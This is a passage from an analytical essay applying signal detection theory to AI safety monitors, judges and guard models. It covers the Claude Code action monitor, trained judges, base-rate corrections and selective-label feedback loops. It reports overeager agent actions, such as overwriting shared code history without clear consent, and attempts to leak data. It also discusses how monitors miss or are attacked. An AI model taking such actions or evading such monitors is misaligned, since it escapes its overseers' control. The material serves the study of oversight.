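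The fall in the 9B model's d′, from 2.54 to 2.19, deserves little weight. When a rate is close to 0% or 100%, a few verdicts change its z a lot. Before training, the model wrongly rejected only about 5 of the 440 successful runs. If it had rejected 10, its d′ would have been 2.25, and most of the fall would disappear. The starting value is also suspicious because it puts one of the least accurate models about level with Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate of the 27 judges, whose d′ is 2.57.

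A difference in how widely the evidence is spread could also explain the fall. If the spread for failed runs were about 1.4 times that for successful ones, the 9B model's two operating points would lie on a single ROC curve, and training would have moved only the model's threshold. Two points are not enough to test this, because some ratio of spreads fits almost any pair.

The pattern is the same on the benchmark's 284 hardest runs, though both models' d′ is lower there. The 35B model's d′ rose from 0.65 to 0.74 while its c fell from 0.66 to 0.11. The 9B model's d′ fell from 0.92 to 0.61, and its c fell from 1.54 to 0.11.

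### How well the objective explains the new line

Sun and colleagues report the effects of the two training stages separately in an appendix. Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the accuracy gain. Reinforcement learning left overall discrimination essentially unchanged but moved the operating point, so the judge caught more failures and recognised fewer successes.

A right verdict earned 0.9 points more than a wrong one on both failed and successful runs, so the reward favoured neither verdict and p* was 0.5. The model's threshold still moved towards flagging, because the model started out too lenient even for a p* of 0.5 and because most of the selected runs were failures it had missed.

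If p* is 0.5, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and d′ is 2.13, the formula from the previous section gives a best c of 0.17 when 41% of runs are failures, as in the supervised examples, and −0.13 when 57% are, as in the benchmark. The trained models ended at −0.03 and 0.01, roughly where the formula predicts. The predictions are much closer to these final values than the models' starting points of 0.39 and 1.02 were.

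However, imitation would have led to nearly the same threshold. By default, the models learned to reproduce reasoning from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose own c on the benchmark is 0.10, and a student that copied its verdicts would also copy its threshold. The supervised labels, the selection of hard runs and the reward all changed between "before" and "after", so OS-Shepherd does not isolate the effect of the objective. It does show that training can remove most of a judge's leniency without making it much better at telling failures from successes.

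The new threshold also carried over to three older benchmarks that used human-written checks and supplied no training data. OS-Shepherd caught more failures where false successes were common and recognised slightly fewer successes elsewhere. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs, stayed about the same.

### Claude Code: a new instruction plus reasoning

Instructions changed the detection threshold in Anthropic's action monitor for Claude Code. Its two stages, a fast filter and a reasoning step that rechecks the filter's flags, receive the same input except for the final instruction.

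Besides the real overeager actions, Anthropic tested 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as posting secrets to an outside server.

| | Fast filter alone | Filter followed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| d′ and c with the overeager actions | 2.88 and −0.07 | 3.61 and 0.85 |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
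| d′ and c with the data leaks | 3.47 and −0.36 | 4.23 and 0.54 |

Discrimination rose by nearly the same amount on both sets of bad actions, and so did the criterion, c. Part of the rise in c follows from the design, because the system blocks an action only after two flags and so can never block more than the filter alone. But the second check is selective, clearing about 95% of the filter's false alarms and only 11% of the overeager actions it correctly flagged.

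With the filter's d′ of 2.88, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.4% through a stricter threshold alone would cause it to miss about 41% of overeager actions. The full system misses 17% because it discriminates better.

The same figures give the likelihood ratio at the line, β, which equals e raised to the power c × d′ for equal-width curves. It rises from about 0.8 for the filter to about 21 for the full system, a factor of 26. If the base rate stays the same, the implied cost of a miss must fall 26-fold relative to that of a false alarm. For the data leaks, the factor is about 34. Anthropic did not write down either cost ratio, but its two instructions and the rule that combines them have the same effect as if it had.

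These d′ values combine a false-positive rate measured on 10,000 ordinary employee actions with a miss rate measured on 52 actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The 52 don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder to catch. If the monitor blocked any such action among the 10,000, the block would count as a false alarm. The comparison between stages is more reliable than the absolute values because both stages were tested on the same actions.

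In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes does not authorise overwriting the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different prompts, but none had benefits that outweighed its drawbacks, as one would expect if the instructions only shifted the detection threshold.

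The monitor's input also affected its detection threshold. The monitor normally receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. A version given only the commands had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In a follow-up of August 2026, Anthropic described a hardened monitor that blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had attacked the earlier version, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Misses on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and lost about 2% of those it had caught. More context should improve discrimination, but a lower detection threshold would also reduce misses, and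 the post includes no new false-positive rate to help distinguish the two effects.

### An agent's account of its work

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues did not change the judges' training or instructions. Each of its 19 tasks had one correct and one faulty recommendation. The researchers tested no account, a short summary, a detailed check of every requirement, and the most elaborate account. The models judged every combination three times, with and without restaurant names in the reviews, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts. The researchers instructed every model to verify the assistant's claims because it was sometimes wrong.

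The average shift towards rejection varied widely between models. Without restaurant names, going from no account to the most elaborate one raised Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 37% to 58%, and MiniMax M2.5's from 53% to 75%. The increases for Claude Opus 4.6 (22% to 30%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26% to 37%) were much smaller, and neither was statistically reliable.

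Missing restaurant names explained much of the problem. In about 60% of the false alarms without names, the judge gave as its reason that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason and cut Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate under the most detailed account from 96% to 65%. Even with names, the rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account became more detailed. In many of the remaining rejections, the judge treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

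Most of the increase came between the short summary and the detailed check, and the longest version was no worse than the detailed one, so length alone does not account for the effect. In the worst case, an engineer could not have filtered out the errors by confidence, because Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

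Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with equal numbers of correct and faulty recommendations, the detailed account is worth its extra false alarms only if a miss is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. Nothing in the experiment made misses more harmful. The threshold moved because the presentation changed, so the study is evidence of how easily a threshold shifts, but it doesn't test whether training objectives set it.

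In OSReward, by contrast, the agent's words made judges too lenient. The difference probably comes from the evidence available to the judges. Chen and colleagues always included a review that exposed the fault, so an account could not conceal an error, but it could add claims that the reviews did not confirm. OSReward's judges saw only the last five screenshots. When these show no trace of an earlier mistake, the judges have to rely on the agent's account. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its monitor's input so that the agent cannot argue for its actions. Restoring the messages and the results of the agent's commands made the monitor worse on the overeager actions.

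### Temperature is a poor threshold control

In experiments with people, changing the payoffs moves the criterion but leaves discrimination unchanged. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each successive piece of text, has the same effect.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model assigned to the words in its answer. A negative c here means a bias toward treating an answer as correct. Cacioli measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

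As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0 on one set of questions, c for the base version of Llama 3 rose from −2.51 to −1.43 and the area rose from 0.751 to 0.857. The model's share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the larger area does not reflect greater knowledge. Temperature changes which answer the model produces, so the items differ from one setting to the next, unlike in a payoff experiment, where a person sees the same items throughout.

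A smaller comparison bears more directly on training. At a temperature of 1, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 discriminated about as well as the base version, scoring 1.39 against 1.45 on a variant of d′ that allows the two distributions to have unequal widths. Its criterion was lower, at −2.40 against −1.92. This is consistent with instruction tuning mainly moving the criterion, but it is only one pair of models, and instruction tuning changes many things at once.

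Prompts that asked for bold or cautious answers did not shift the criterion consistently. The cautious prompt made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of questions and reduced their discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25, while the criterion moved by at most 0.11. Such prompts may be too vague, since stated cost ratios did shift most of the models in the emergency-care study described earlier. The models tested here were also much smaller than those companies now use as monitors.

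Cacioli's confidence data can be used to test whether the distributions of evidence for correct and wrong answers are equally wide, which a single pair of rates cannot show. In all 42 conditions, the evidence was more widely spread for correct answers than for wrong ones, by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.9. This range includes the factor of 1.4 that would explain the 9B judge's falling d′, although judging computer tasks is a different problem. The absolute values should be treated with caution because a human check found that the automatic scoring had marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong.

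### FlipAct: moving the line without moving ability

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, came closest to changing only a model's threshold. They studied when language models judge that an action is warranted, a decision with the same form as a monitor's decision to flag. In their test, FlipAct, a model reads a description of a situation and a tool, then judges whether using the tool is wise.

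A fixed rule calculates how strong the case for acting is. Let v be how far the situation is from normal and let m be the change that the tool makes, with a sign for its direction. The evidence score is

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

which is how much closer the tool brings things to normal. A very dry room has a v of −2. A humidifier that adds 2 steps of moisture scores +2 there, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 scores −3. The right answer is "yes" whenever ΔU is above zero. Each model's rate of "yes" answers is then fitted by the curve

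P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures discrimination. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, and a positive τ means reluctance to act. Zero means the same thing for every model, so τ can be compared directly across models, whereas c depends on the items in each test.

Dong and colleagues fitted 44 open models. Discrimination generally grew with size within a model family, but size did not set the threshold, τ. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models that answered without extended reasoning and had a well-determined τ, 18 were reluctant to act.

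Some of that reluctance was only a preference for the word "no". The researchers tested 16 models with the question reversed, asking for example whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In 4 of them, the preference for "no" explained most of the apparent reluctance. A monitor that answers "yes" to block and "no" to allow, as Anthropic's fast filter does, could have the same bias.

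The researchers first moved the threshold with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. The vector separates the model's own "yes" answers from its "no" answers. On When2Call, a separate test of when to call a software tool, Mistral Small made a call in 37% of cases without steering and 55% with it. Its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by about three points.

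The researchers then distilled the shift into the weights of four models by training each one, without steering, to reproduce the answers of its steered copy. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the correct answers instead. Both kinds of training used the same 940 questions, and the models that learned correct answers also got 263 more. The researchers tested all of the models on questions about other situations and tools.

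| Slope a and crossing point τ | Before training | After copying the steered model | After learning correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 and +2.33 | 0.55 and −2.11 | 1.09 and −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 and +1.88 | 0.73 and +0.86 | 1.22 and +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 and +2.17 | 0.35 and +0.30 | 1.56 and −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 and +3.47 | 0.42 and +0.19 | 1.16 and +0.08 |

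Copying the steered model moved the threshold, τ, towards acting in all four cases, without a statistically significant change in slope. The evidence that the slope stayed the same is firm for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma but inconclusive for the other two. A random vector of the same size moved τ at most a fifth as far. The direction of the shift is more certain than the exact values of τ, because the models respond mainly to whether an action helps or harms and hardly at all to how much. Some never reach 50% "yes" answers, so their crossing point lies outside the data.

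Training on the correct answers improved discrimination in every model and brought τ close to zero. A τ near zero would be expected, since the questions were balanced between "yes" and "no" and the training target treated both errors equally. OS-Shepherd's move to the midpoint fits the same prediction. But the better discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks, where training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

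The copied threshold transferred better. In all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that the researchers scored, training made the model more likely to act. The effect on accuracy depended on how often the model had acted before training. Where one of the Qwen models had acted too rarely, balanced accuracy usually rose, by up to about five points. Where a model had already acted too often, accuracy mostly held steady or fell by up to four points, and in one case it fell by about ten.

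FlipAct isolates the effect of the training target better than OS-Shepherd or Claude Code does, because the models and most of the questions stayed the same while the target changed. But neither target set penalties for misses or false alarms. The ransomware detectors described in the previous section test the effect of penalties more directly, since their developers compared equal with unequal penalties, but those detectors were not language models.

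## How the share of bad cases moves the threshold

A model trained to minimise expected cost learns the base rate of its training data. When an item is ambiguous, the model's best estimate of the chance that it is bad is how often items with that much evidence were bad in training, which depends on the share of bad items in the training set. At 2.67 on the example monitor's scale, the bad curve is 33 times as high as the benign one. An item there is bad 97% of the time if half of the training items are bad, 25% of the time if 1% are, and 3% of the time if 0.1% are.

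Developers often gather bad examples on purpose, because a random sample would contain very few. Suppose they train the example monitor on half bad and half benign items, set p* to 0.25 and use it where 1% of items are bad. Its threshold is 1.13 above the benign centre, which gives 97% recall, a 13% false-positive rate and 7% precision. Reviewers would open about 1,370 items a day to find 97 bad ones.

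Someone will soon ask for a stricter threshold, and at these costs they will be right. But their complaint isn't enough to determine how much stricter it should be. Tightening the threshold until 90% of flags were correct would reduce recall to 36%, while the costs justify a threshold with 63% recall.

### Correcting the odds, or the training set

The right amount follows from Bayes' rule. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction for any number of classes. With two classes, we divide out the old base-rate odds and multiply by the new ones:

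new odds = old odds × [b_new / (1 − b_new)] / [b_train / (1 − b_train)]

For the monitor trained on balanced data, the multiplier is 1/99. When it assigns an item a 25% probability of being bad, the true probability is about 0.3%. To flag only items whose true probability is above 25%, it needs a cutoff of 97% on its own scale. That cutoff returns the threshold to 2.67 and recall to 63% without retraining.

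Elkan derived a rule for making the change in the training set instead. Let p₀ be the cutoff that the learning method applies, usually 0.5. Multiplying the number of benign examples by n divides the odds that the model learns by n, so the model flags at true odds of n × p₀/(1 − p₀). Setting this equal to p*/(1 − p*) gives

n = [p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

With p* at 0.25 and p₀ at 0.5, n is 1/3, so the developers would keep 3,300 of every 9,900 benign examples. They must choose these at random or in another way that keeps the same mix of benign examples.

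The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the p* that a given n implies. Cutting 9,900 benign examples to 100 makes n equal to 1/99, which corresponds to a p* of 0.01. A developer who balances such a dataset and keeps the default cutoff of 0.5 is therefore treating a correct verdict on a bad item as worth 99 times as much as one on a benign item, probably without meaning to.

Correcting twice is another easy mistake. If the developers retrained the example monitor with the true 1% share of bad cases and then divided its odds by 99, recall would fall to 12%.

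*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested how balancing the training data affects a simple statistical model that predicts ovarian cancer. Of the 2,695 patients in the training set, 19% had a malignant tumour. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model trained on the original data had a recall of about 30% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Three ways of balancing the data raised recall to around 70% and the false-positive rate to around 24%. Lowering the original model's cutoff to 0.19 had much the same effect.

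Calculated from the midpoints of the published ranges, d′ is 1.2 before balancing and 1.3 after it, while c falls from about 1.1 to about 0.1. The formula for the best criterion predicts a fall from 1.15 to 0. Balancing therefore moved the threshold almost exactly as predicted and barely changed discrimination. It also made the model greatly overestimate the risk of cancer. By the study's measure, doctors who relied on those probabilities and treated everyone above 30% would have done more harm than good.

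### When nobody knows the new base rate

The correction needs the base rate among the items the model sees in use, which is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues proposed estimating it from unlabelled items. Their procedure takes the training base rate as its first estimate. It then corrects every probability using the current estimate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles.

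They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test items, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Accuracy still rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. The same error of 4.7 percentage points would matter far more for the example monitor. If its developers took the base rate to be 5.7% instead of 1%, the monitor would raise about 190 false alarms a day instead of 38.

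Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, applied the procedure to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. Jev has no training base rate for a new task, so they used its average prediction on a development set instead. Under simulated changes in class frequencies, the correction reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where it was initially worst calibrated. The effect on the other three datasets was not statistically significant. Recalibrating on labelled examples helped much more.

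The changes in frequency did less damage than Jev's existing calibration error. But the changes were moderate, so a monitor trained on balanced data and then used at a 1% base rate may perform worse.

Both the correction and the estimate assume that only the shares have changed and that bad items look the same as before. This assumption is doubtful when a company replaces the AI system that the monitor oversees, because a new system may fail in new ways.

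### When the overseen system improves

Base rates also change after a monitor goes into use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early oesophageal cancer, lists selective sampling and the season among the causes in medicine. In AI oversight, a likely cause is that the overseen system improves.

Suppose a new version of that system makes a tenth as many mistakes, so 0.1% of items are bad. Each remaining mistake is as harmful as before, so p* is still 0.25. The table uses the earlier invented values, where each hit gains 9 units and each false alarm loses 3.

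| Example monitor (illustration), 10,000 items a day | Trained at 50%, used at 1% | Trained and used at 1% | Trained at 1%, used at 0.1% | Trained and used at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line above the benign centre | 1.13 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.44 |
| Recall | 97% | 63% | 63% | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 13% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| Flags a day | about 1,370 | 101 | 45 | 6 |
| Precision | 7% | 62% | 14% | 53% |
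| Bad items missed a day | 3 | 37 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Net value a day | about −2,940 | 454 | −58 | 21 |

If nobody changes the threshold, recall stays at 63% but precision falls to 14%. The monitor is then worse than no monitor, because the time reviewers spend on false alarms outweighs the value assigned to the six daily catches. Retraining at the new base rate makes the monitor worth running again, but recall drops to 33%.

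The number of bad items that get through falls from 37 a day to about 7 because the overseen system produces so few, even though the monitor catches only a third of them instead of almost two thirds. If misses and false alarms are weighted correctly, the lower recall is the right response to rarity. Each bad item is as harmful as before, but reviewers would have to open many more harmless items to find it.

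Recall keeps falling as the system improves and bad cases become rarer. At a base rate of 0.01%, the share of true attacks in the security operation that Ndichu and colleagues describe, the example monitor's best recall would be 11%. A monitor trained on cost alone would flag almost nothing from a very reliable system, including the rare failure that people most wanted it to catch. Human reviewers also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which would lower recall further.

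### When the higher threshold is a mistake

The same drop in recall is wrong if the objective understates the harm of a miss. Keeping recall at 63% when 0.1% of items are bad would require a C_saved of about 92 instead of 10. A value of 92 may be more accurate for a monitor whose misses could destroy a production database. If so, the threshold was already too high before the system improved, because a C_saved of 92 would have justified 87% recall at the 1% base rate.

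A team can check its stated costs by asking how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more failure. A p* of 0.25 means three, and a C_saved of 92 means about thirty. If the team would accept thirty, the stated costs are wrong, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct them.

Improving a model can also change which failures remain. Frequent, trivial mistakes may be easier to remove than rare, serious ones. The average remaining failure would then be more serious, so C_saved should rise as the base rate falls. The remaining failures may also be subtler and harder to detect. If the example monitor's d′ fell from 3 to 2.5 as the base rate dropped to 0.1%, its recall at the optimal threshold for the original costs would be only 14%.

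Sometimes the base rate in the training data is an accident of how someone collected it. Suppose the developers train the example monitor on logs from an unusually quiet month, when 0.1% of items were bad, and then use it where 1% are bad. Recall is 33%, when it should be 63%. But precision is 92%, so reviewers see few false alarms and have no reason to complain. This makes an accidental shortage of bad examples harder to notice than a surplus, which produces many false alarms. The remedy is to correct the odds and leave the costs unchanged.

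### Training mix in guard models and AI judges

Guard models are monitors that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Several of the following studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to isolating how the share of unsafe training examples affects both recall and the false-positive rate, but none does so completely.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes preliminary experiments at Alibaba in which doubling the share of safe training examples, compared with an equal mix of safe and unsafe ones, made the guard more permissive. It reclassified some borderline items from unsafe to safe. If doubling meant two safe examples for every unsafe one, theory predicts a small threshold shift that would lower recall from 93% to 90% in a monitor with a d′ of 3 whose threshold started at the midpoint. The report gives no rates to compare with this prediction.

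The team then used the effect deliberately, training pairs of guards on different mixes and labelling an item "controversial" when their verdicts differed. The report describes the guard trained on extra safe examples as tending to answer "unsafe", which is backwards and probably a labelling error in the report.

*TWGuard* (2026) reports both rates. Its developers adapted Meta's Llama Guard to Taiwanese slang and culture, then trained variants on different mixes of training data. The test set had 133 unsafe and 532 safe items.

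| | Natural mix | Balanced, with augmentation | Balanced, without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of training data | 7.18% | 50% | 49.6% |
| Training examples | 16,267 | 2,336 | 1,078 |
| Recall | 94.0% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| False-positive rate | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The guard trained on the natural mix flags less, as theory predicts. But it was trained on seven times as many examples as the larger balanced set contains, and its advantage comes from very few verdicts. It missed 3 more unsafe items and wrongly flagged 4 fewer safe ones than the balanced guard that used augmentation (artificially varied copies of examples). Augmentation alone removed another 4 false alarms while hardly changing the class balance, so class shares cannot explain all of the threshold's movement.

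Some experiments cannot detect a change in threshold. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) trained models on computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. It then measured how well each model ranked safe commands above malicious ones, which does not depend on the threshold.

The kind of harmless example matters as well as the number. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) kept the two classes equal in size but changed the harmless examples. One guard's harmless examples were all safe requests that contained a word associated with harm. It saw no ordinary prompts in training and gave 7% to 11% of them scores near the maximum, so the cutoff had to rise to 0.9995 and recall fell to 40%. Training on both kinds of harmless request fixed this. The odds correction would not have helped, because the class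 shares did not cause the problem.

### Judges trained by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning may exaggerate an imbalance between labels in the training data. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to decide whether each step in a mathematical solution is correct. The judge earned 1 point for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise. The researchers normally balanced the two labels by removing examples of the more common one. When they skipped this for their 7-billion-parameter model, its score on a test of finding the first error, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Without balancing, the judge was much better at accepting correct solutions but much worse at finding errors.

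The imbalance may have been quite mild. The only published share for this labelling method, which comes from a smaller model's data, is 56.5% correct steps. With a d′ of 2, that share should raise c by only about 0.13. The training method may explain the larger effect. The judge learns by comparing four sampled verdicts on the same step, and a step gives no training signal once all four agree. A judge that drifts towards "correct" could therefore stop receiving the signal that would reverse the drift. Xiong and colleagues observed such stalls in early runs and changed the training settings to reduce them, but the judge trained on unbalanced data still ended up biased.

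Even the examples in a prompt can act as a base rate. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, asked a judge model to accept or reject answers to questions about videos, and changed only the four worked examples in its prompt. In one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted about 55% when two of its examples were "yes" and two were "no", and 86% when three were "yes". If the bad items are the answers that humans rejected, the judge's recall on them fell from 54–62% to 24%.

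Three "no" examples had no matching effect, and acceptance was 58%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so the "no" examples only cancelled that lean. Each skew had just one set of examples, and the "yes" set also covered a different mix of question types. In a separate comparison with a single example in the prompt, scores were also 5 to 7 points higher when that example was a "yes".

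## What happens when only flagged items are checked

Reviewers give a verdict on each item a monitor flags, and these verdicts become new training data. The data leave out most of the monitor's misses, so a base rate estimated from them can be too low even when the overseen system has not changed. If developers retrain the monitor using that estimate, its threshold rises.

### How a flag becomes a training label

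The loop has four steps:

1. The monitor flags some items and passes the rest.
2. Reviewers confirm or dismiss each flag.
3. Developers store the verdicts as labels. Items that the monitor passed either count as benign or drop out of the data.
4. Developers retrain the monitor or adjust its threshold, and the next round begins.

When reviewers check only flagged items, they label false alarms by dismissing them, but they never see the items the monitor missed. Those items get no label, or a wrong one if passed items count as benign. Reviewers' verdicts can therefore show that a monitor flags too much, but not that it flags too little, unless a missed item later causes trouble that somebody traces back to it.

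Statisticians call such data selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates them with bail decisions, the main example in a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on such data. Many of those corrections give extra weight to the kinds of case that are rarely labeled. A monitor with a fixed threshold sends reviewers nothing that scores below it, so there are no labeled examples from that range to reweight.

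Dropping the passed items is safer than counting them as benign, but only under favourable conditions. Among flagged items, the labels give the correct rate of bad items at each strength of evidence. A model of the right form could extend that relationship correctly to items below the threshold, but the data can't be used to check whether the relationship holds there.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to the largest error the model allows. In the paper's example, every loan applicant would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which cannot be negative and which raises the score of a group making up 10% of applicants by as much as it lowers the score of the other 90%. With complete data, the best weight is zero. A lender who starts with any positive weight lends only to the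 small group, all of whom repay, so retraining raises the weight to its limit. The model then rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, with the highest confidence that limit allows.

### Retraining the example monitor

Suppose the developers of the example monitor count every passed item as benign and use the share of confirmed bad items as the new base rate. They change nothing else, so d′ stays at 3 and p* at 0.25. In the first round, reviewers confirm 63 bad items out of 10,000, so the estimated base rate falls from 1% to 0.63%, although 1% of items are still bad.

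| Example monitor (illustration) | Start | After one retraining | After two | Settled | Settled, if reviewers dismiss one true flag in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated base rate | 1% | 0.63% | 0.57% | 0.55% | 0.41% |
| Line above the benign centre | 2.67 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.96 |
| Recall | 63.1% | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.4% | 51.5% |
| Flags a day | 101 | 81 | 77 | 76 | 67 |
| Precision | 62% | 71% | 72% | 73% | 77% |
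| Bad items missed a day | 37 | 43 | 44 | 45 | 49 |

Reviewers would probably welcome the change, since they open a quarter fewer items and find a larger share of them bad. But the monitor now flags an item only if its true probability of being bad is above 38%, instead of the 25% implied by the stated costs. This is equivalent to raising C_verification from 1 to 2.5. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one true flag in five, the share of flags they confirm would rise from 50% to 62%, but recall would fall by more than 11 points.

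Recall stops falling because each drop causes a much smaller one. The base rate enters the criterion as a logarithm divided by d′, so a 10% cut in the estimated base rate moves the criterion by only 0.035. That lowers recall by about 2.5% of its value, and the estimate then falls by the same percentage. The successive drops in recall are 6.0, 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, shrinking towards zero.

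A weaker monitor has no such protection. With a d′ of 2 and the same costs, recall starts at 23% and falls to 7%, then 2%, then 0.3%, until the monitor flags almost nothing. The loop is also worse when bad items are rarer. If 0.1% of items are bad, the monitor with a d′ of 3 starts at the correct recall of 33% and settles near 13%.

Recall can fall further if retraining changes more than the base rate. Suppose the monitor relearns from each round's labels how likely an item is to be bad at each strength of evidence. All items just below the threshold are labeled "benign", including the bad ones. A model that could perfectly separate items on either side of the threshold would keep it where it was, but real models give similar items similar probabilities, so the false labels lower the estimates for items just above the threshold.

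If the model gives equal weight to the items on either side of the line, it learns half the true probability there. With p* at 0.25, the line then rises until the true probability there is 50%, and recall settles at 49%. If reviewers also dismiss one in five correct flags, recall settles at 42%. If the items below the line get more than three quarters of the weight, the learned probability at the line stays under 0.25 wherever the line is, and the monitor eventually flags nothing. Keeping the labels from earlier rounds would slow this decline, because they include correct verdicts on items that the monitor no longer flags.

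### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a mathematical model of one-sided feedback. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. Tasting an apple corresponds to a monitor flagging an item.

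Suppose one recurring kind of item is bad, all others are benign, and the learner doesn't know which kind is bad. If every item is checked, the learner can pass everything until its first mistake, then flag that kind from then on. But a learner that passes everything when only flagged items are checked never finds out about its mistakes, so it keeps missing the bad kind.

A learner that checks only flagged items can keep missing a bad kind of item because it never checks the ones it passes. It can avoid this by checking a random share q of the items it would otherwise pass. Over T items, it wastes about qT checks on benign items and misses the bad kind up to about 1/q times before checking one. The total, qT + 1/q, is smallest when q is 1/√T. For 10,000 items, the learner should check 1%, which results in about 100 wasted checks and up to about 100 misses.

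Helmbold and colleagues proved a general bound of this form. If a learner with full feedback makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, a randomised version of it with one-sided feedback makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes. In the simple case, M₊ is 0 and M₋ is 1, so the bound is 200 mistakes for 10,000 items.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Apple Tasting* that when one of the rules available to the learner is always right, the number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows with the square root of time, or grows in proportion to time.

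The number of mistakes stays bounded when, for example, the learner has a finite list of candidate rules. If the learner flags every item that any remaining rule classifies as bad, it never misses a bad item, and every false alarm eliminates at least one rule. Mistakes grow with the square root of time in cases like the recurring bad kind, where the list of possible bad kinds is infinite. They grow in proportion to time when the set of possible rules is so rich that even full feedback would not help. Square-root growth never occurs with full feedback, so it is caused by the one-sided feedback.

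Reviewers make errors, so no rule will match every label a real monitor receives. Raman and colleagues proved that, with noisy labels, the smallest achievable number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly with the square root of time. This result holds only if the learner keeps checking. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order in which it judges a fixed set of items. This helps with some sets of rules, but square-root growth remains for others.

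### Why some items must be checked against the model's verdict

When only flagged items are checked, a learner gets labels for the items it wrongly flags but not for those it wrongly passes. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved that this can make an error permanent. They studied a greedy learner, which acts on its current best estimate and retrains on the resulting labels. In their example, a tenth of the items belong to a kind that shares no features with the rest, and flagging that kind is correct by a narrow margin. An unlucky first sample can put the learner's estimate for that kind below the cutoff. The learner then stops flagging those items, gets no more labels for them, and never corrects the mistake.

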